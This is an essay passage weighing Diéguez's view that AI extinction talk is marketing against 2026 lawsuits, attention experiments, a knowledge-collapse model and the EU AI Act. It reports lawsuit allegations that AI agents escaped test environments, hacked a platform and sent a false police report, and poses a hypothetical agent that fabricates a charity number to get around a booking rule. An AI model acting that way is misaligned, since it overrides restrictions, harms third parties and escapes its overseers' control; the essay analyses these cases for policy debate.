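Diéguez ends the essay with the answer Gemini, Google's AI, gave when he asked whether the executives were sincere. The answer was that many may be truly terrified, but that the same rhetoric is also a very effective marketing tool that helps them influence politics and attract capital. Diéguez calls this a good answer and jokes that it may even have been worth the electricity and water. But the answer is not evidence of what the executives believe, because a language model composes its answers from patterns in what people have written,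 including a great deal of criticism like his, and has no access to the executives' thoughts.

By the end of 2026 there was better evidence, and much of it supported the opposite conclusion. On 12 November four American non-profit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want a court to bar the companies from further developing their most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices.

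Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses AI executives' own warnings against them. It quotes Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that in the meantime "there will be great companies created". This remark supports Diéguez's suspicion better than any in his own essay. The complaint also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who puts the chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. The plaintiffs do not dispute the danger, and write that the companies are "not wrong" about it.

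The plaintiffs also cite incidents involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. They write that in July hundreds of agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. They add that agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The court has not yet decided whether any of this justifies a halt. But if executives talked about extinction to keep regulators away, they gave the plaintiffs material to demand a halt, which is far stricter than ordinary regulation.

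Some states have also gone to court. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states want to bar the company from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure alignment. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that some chief executives have themselves supported slowing down. President Trump's administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale, though its stated reason is competition with China.

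Swoboda and colleagues had already argued that warnings of extinction strengthen the case for regulation. They note that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the dangers of their products, and that the governor of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk partly because it could burden the state's AI companies. They too have a side in the dispute, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development.

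A narrower version of the marketing claim withstands these objections. It holds that a company may warn of disaster to look responsible while it lobbies against any law that would bind it. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* reports that when dozens of technology companies published an open letter about the threats from AI, Public Citizen accused them of hypocrisy because the industry had spent years trying to block regulation. J. B. Branch of Public Citizen said that companies fight "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then "cry for help". Establishing the narrower claim would require comparing what each company says in public with what it asks of legislators. Even if the claim were established, the warning might still be true, and Public Citizen itself believes the companies about the danger although it distrusts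 them.

### Where the money and attention go

Diéguez also claims that these ideas already influence policy, because they help to justify spending more on some things, such as AI research, at the expense of others, though he says that their wider social importance remains to be seen. He names no budget or programme, and he does not say whether he means research to make AI more powerful or research to make it safer. More powerful AI may increase the danger that safety research is meant to reduce.

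*The toxic ideology of longtermism* reports that groups linked to effective altruism came to direct more than 400 million dollars a year. The charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, committed 14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and 15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another such organisation. These sums show that longtermist institutions attracted rich donors, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to people whom AI harms today.

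Commercial investment is much larger. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does. They also cite evidence that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding. Neither side has identified a specific sum that moved from work on present harms to work on future ones.

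The better-known form of the distraction claim concerns public attention, which researchers can test directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 from the United States. Some people read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

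Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, they should also have lowered the ratings of those harms. The table shows those ratings.

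| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
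| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P means that chance alone would seldom produce a difference this large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The only result that meets this standard is a rise in concern. The fall of 0.42 in the second experiment narrowly fails to meet it. That fall is the only hint of distraction, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in the third experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

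This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes people forget about bias or jobs, but it doesn't show the effect of years of such headlines. It also can't settle Diéguez's claim about resources, because a participant can give every harm a high score, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. Hoes and Gilardi did not study grants, lobbying or the drafting of laws. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats funding and regulators' attention as open questions. It discusses the experiments alongside the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

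Diéguez told Catalán that extreme stories dominate discussion and frighten or excite people the most. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, however, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners seem to have noticed this. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit wrote of the death of every human being in their complaint, but Public Citizen chose bioweapons and cyberattacks for the headline of its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026).

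## 2025 and 2026: which risks come first and how to regulate them

Most of the dangers on Diéguez's list already affect people. He told Catalán that technology companies infringe the right to privacy, and cited *Privacidad es poder* by the philosopher Carissa Véliz. He thinks they also threaten the right to good information. He complains most sharply that companies train language models such as ChatGPT on copyrighted texts and artworks, which he calls stealing, and that these systems then replace the same authors in their work.

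Whether such training is theft depends on the law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved that right. A lost job may involve no wrongdoing. A translator whose clients switch to a machine loses her living even if the machine's developer paid for every text used to train it. Paying authors would therefore settle the copyright complaint but would not bring back her clients.

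Diéguez worries more broadly that a few executives are making decisions for everyone. He borrows the phrase "technological somnambulism" from the American political theorist Langdon Winner, who thought societies were sleepwalking through changes in the conditions of their existence. Diéguez uses it to describe the habit of letting an elite decide how people will live. Without regulation, he says, men like Sam Altman and Elon Musk will decide what AI is for, and therefore what the economy will look like in the coming years.

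In his February essay, Diéguez gives Peter Thiel as an example of this power. Thiel financed J. D. Vance's entry into politics, Vance is now vice-president of the United States, and Thiel's company Palantir has signed contracts worth 10 billion dollars with the Trump administration. This worry does not depend on any forecast that AI will keep improving. But a rich contractor could buy influence without AI, so regulating AI alone would not remove this problem.

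### Catastrophes he finds more likely

Diéguez accepts that humanity could die out. He told Catalán that climate change, nuclear war or a terrible epidemic might end our species before evolution turned it into another. He did not mention AI there. In the essay he adds an enormous economic crisis and a decline of nature so severe that people could not survive it. He also cites the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. In January 2025 the *Bulletin* set it at 89 seconds to midnight, closer than at any time in the Cold War.

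The clock is a committee's judgement, much as Ord's one in ten for AI is one philosopher's. Someone who gives Ord's figure very little weight cannot consistently give much weight to the clock. The dangers also overlap. If an AI system helped someone design a lethal virus, AI would be one of the causes of the epidemic on Diéguez's list.

Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, whom Diéguez cites on such weapons, also warn of an "infoapocalypse", the moment when society can no longer cope with the flood of unreliable material that AI produces, and shared knowledge and trust break down. Six months later Diéguez discussed how AI could also damage shared knowledge by giving people excellent advice.

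### How good advice could destroy knowledge

In August 2026 Diéguez published an essay on AI and the human mind, *¿Transformará la IA en el futuro la mente humana?*, in the magazine Jot Down. It opens with an idea he calls disturbing, that very accurate AI agents could improve everyone's decisions for a while but eventually destroy the knowledge that people hold in common. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) argues this using a mathematical model.

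The model assumes that a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from bonds, and knowledge of her own situation, such as how much risk she can bear. Neither is much use without the other. People usually acquire both through the same effort, and the general knowledge can benefit everyone else. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, gives the example of a programmer who finds the cause of a rare bug. She mainly wants to repair her own system, but other programmers benefit if she explains the solution on a public forum. She has little reason to consider that benefit when she decides how hard to work.

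Now suppose everyone has an AI agent that advises them on their own situation. The advice is good, so people study less, and each of them is better off for it. But they also contribute less general knowledge, which needs constant renewal because the world changes. As this shared knowledge shrinks, people struggle to make sense of their own case, so studying becomes less rewarding and they study even less.

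An example with invented numbers shows how this can run out of control. Suppose a fifth of a community's general knowledge goes out of date every year, and people learn enough to replace it. A stock of 100 units then loses 20 and gains 20 each year. If AI advice halves what people learn and they keep learning 10 units a year, the stock falls towards 50 and settles there, because a fifth of 50 is 10. But if the smaller stock discourages them further, they learn less than 10, and the stock may keep falling until nothing is left.

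Whether this happens depends on how accurate the AI is and how readily people give up learning. If they give it up easily, the model can have a tipping point, and a community keeps its general knowledge only if it starts above that level. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy a community loses its general knowledge however much it starts with. The personal advice then becomes useless too, because nobody has the background to apply it. In professions with compulsory training, knowledge erodes but does not vanish.

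As evidence, Acemoglu and colleagues cite falling activity on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and a drop in the reading and writing of Wikipedia articles that ChatGPT can replace. These findings support the claim that people contribute less when AI can answer their questions. They do not show that programmers know less than before, or that the decline causes further decline, as a collapse would require.

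Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical, never overlap, and each make a single choice about effort. She argues that including a grandmother figure would change the model's main results about stability. In real life older people teach younger ones, and some people study for pleasure however good the available advice is, so a fall to zero is hard to believe, though a long decline remains possible.

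AI might also add to knowledge by making discoveries itself. According to the MIT Stone Center, public knowledge would still erode unless this contribution was very strong. AI systems already contribute to mathematics, but a proof that hardly anyone understands does little to help people make decisions.

The model implies a drastic policy in which governments would first suspend AI agents until the stock of knowledge had recovered, and then permanently limit how accurate their advice could be. Patients would have good reason to object if the advice their doctors received had been made less accurate on purpose. Better ways of sharing knowledge, such as open repositories and well-run forums, would be much easier to defend, and in the model they make people better off however accurate AI is.

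Diéguez explains in Jot Down that the loss would also degrade the human-made data on which companies train AI models, so their output could stop reflecting reality. The scenario falls between present harms and speculative ones, because people already consult chatbots instead of forums but nobody has observed a collapse. A permanent collapse could meet Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, even without a machine takeover or any deaths.

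### Aircraft, medicines and Silicon Valley

Diéguez told Catalán that governments regulate every other powerful technology, including aircraft, cars, medicines and gene editing, and asked why AI should be the exception. He said strict rules had benefited aviation. He called the EU's AI Act exemplary (*modélica*) and much of the criticism of it unfair. He said the United States had also begun to regulate AI but stopped after Donald Trump's election victory.

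The comparison implies more than the Act requires. An authority must examine the evidence and approve a new airliner or medicine before the manufacturer can sell it, but a company can release a new language model in the EU without such approval. The company does its own assessment of the model, and officials can check it. Diéguez does not say whether AI companies should need approval before release.

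Aviation also became safe partly because investigators find out why an aircraft crashed and regulators then order changes to others. This method suits any harm that people can survive and study, such as a privacy breach or bad medical advice. Only the checks before release could help against the disaster that Yudkowsky and Soares fear, because nobody would be left to investigate it.

Diéguez also wants to reduce the power and political influence of large companies, which he considers difficult but possible. In the essay he takes up the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's demand that society contain Silicon Valley. He thinks this is easier and more urgent than containing AI itself, which Suleyman and Bhaskar propose. A government can, after all, inspect a company's offices and accounts. But strict safety rules can strengthen the companies he wants to weaken. Certifying an airliner costs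 so much that Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the large ones, and if AI required similar approval, Google could afford it more easily than a small rival. So Diéguez would also need strong competition law.

He would also like people to ask what they want AI for. Here he draws on the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote about technology in the 1930s. As Diéguez explained to Catalán, Ortega thought technology mainly serves needs that are not necessary for survival but make a life human, such as listening to music or reading a book. It lets people become "novelists" of themselves, who invent their own lives. But when technology advances too fast, people no longer know what to wish for, which Ortega called the "crisis of desires". Diéguez sees this crisis in AI. In the essay he asks why companies put so much effort and energy into being first to build a general AI. He adds that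 laws, schools and other institutions are technologies too, and have done as much for human well-being as machines have.

Governments can regulate AI while people still debate what it is for. They certified aircraft without agreeing on what flying was for, and people with different hopes for AI can agree that it should not leak medical records. The debate about purpose matters most for general AI, because society still has to decide whether it wants that technology at all.

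### What the EU enforces and what it postponed

Diéguez praised the AI Act in November 2025. On the 19th of that month the European Commission proposed to delay part of it, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators separated the AI amendments from the rest and hurried them through so that they would take effect before the rules for high-risk systems did, on 2 August 2026. The Act now applies in these stages:

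| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on AI practices that the Act treats as unacceptable |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and new transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without consent |
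| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents from their providers, examine the models and order changes. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore have to pay up to €1.5 billion.

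High-risk systems include many that employers, banks, schools and the police use to make decisions about people. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* attributes the delay to missing technical standards, without which companies could not tell how to prove compliance. This is a reasonable justification, but the delay leaves people waiting longer for protection from harms that already occur. It came from practical problems and complaints by industry and member states, rather than from distraction by talk of extinction.

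The Act covers only some of the harms Diéguez lists. Providers of general-purpose models must respect authors' reservations of copyright and publish a summary of their training material, but the Act does not make them pay authors. The transparency rules cover deepfakes and chatbots that people might mistake for a person. The Act does not stop employers from replacing workers with AI. Privacy falls mainly under the EU's data protection law. The Commission also wants to amend that law, and the changes are still under negotiation. The EU also applies other laws to AI. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images linked to its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform.

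For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act adds a duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety, rights or society. Its preamble mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. The EU's code of practice for providers goes further by naming loss of control as a systemic risk, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signing the code is voluntary, but Help Net Security notes that it gives companies a documented way to show compliance.

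The law that Diéguez holds up as a model therefore covers a danger close to the one he considers speculative. The Commission can already enforce that part, while the rules on hiring and lending do not apply until December 2027. Diéguez can accept this without contradicting himself, because a company can check whether people can stop its model without predicting a superintelligence or estimating the chance of extinction. But he would have to accept that regulation should take the fear of losing control into account, even if some executives exploit that fear.

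### When an agent gets round a restriction

Concrete harms and speculative ones can be hard to separate. The plaintiffs in the November lawsuit allege that AI agents escaped from protected environments. A smaller, hypothetical case illustrates the difficulty more clearly. A company tests an agent on the open internet and asks it to book a hall. The booking site accepts only registered charities, so the agent makes up a charity number and completes the booking. The company finds out two months later, after a real charity has lost the hall.

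This could be an ordinary product safety failure. The company tested software on the open internet and took two months to discover what the software had done. A machine doesn't need long-term plans to make up a charity number. Diéguez's preferred approach suits this kind of case well, since regulators could require secure test environments and prompt accident reports. But the AI Act may not always help, because it exempts much of the testing that companies do before they put a model on the market.

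The made-up number also resembles what people who worry about controlling AI have predicted, which is that a system pursuing a goal will treat restrictions as obstacles. The agent in the example does so although it is far from superintelligent, and the harm may stay small only because its abilities are limited. Still, getting round a restriction is much less extreme than hiding its intentions or resisting being switched off. A real case of this kind would support only one step in the argument that machines could take over.

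Either reading would justify better isolation and monitoring. If the cause is careless testing, such incidents should become rarer once companies secure their test environments, even if the models grow more capable. If the cause is the way the models pursue goals, they will probably find ways around each new barrier. The charity actually lost its booking, whereas what a stronger model would do in the same position is a forecast. Regulators have to rely on such forecasts. When they approve a medicine, for example, they use a trial on a few thousand patients to judge what it will do to millions.
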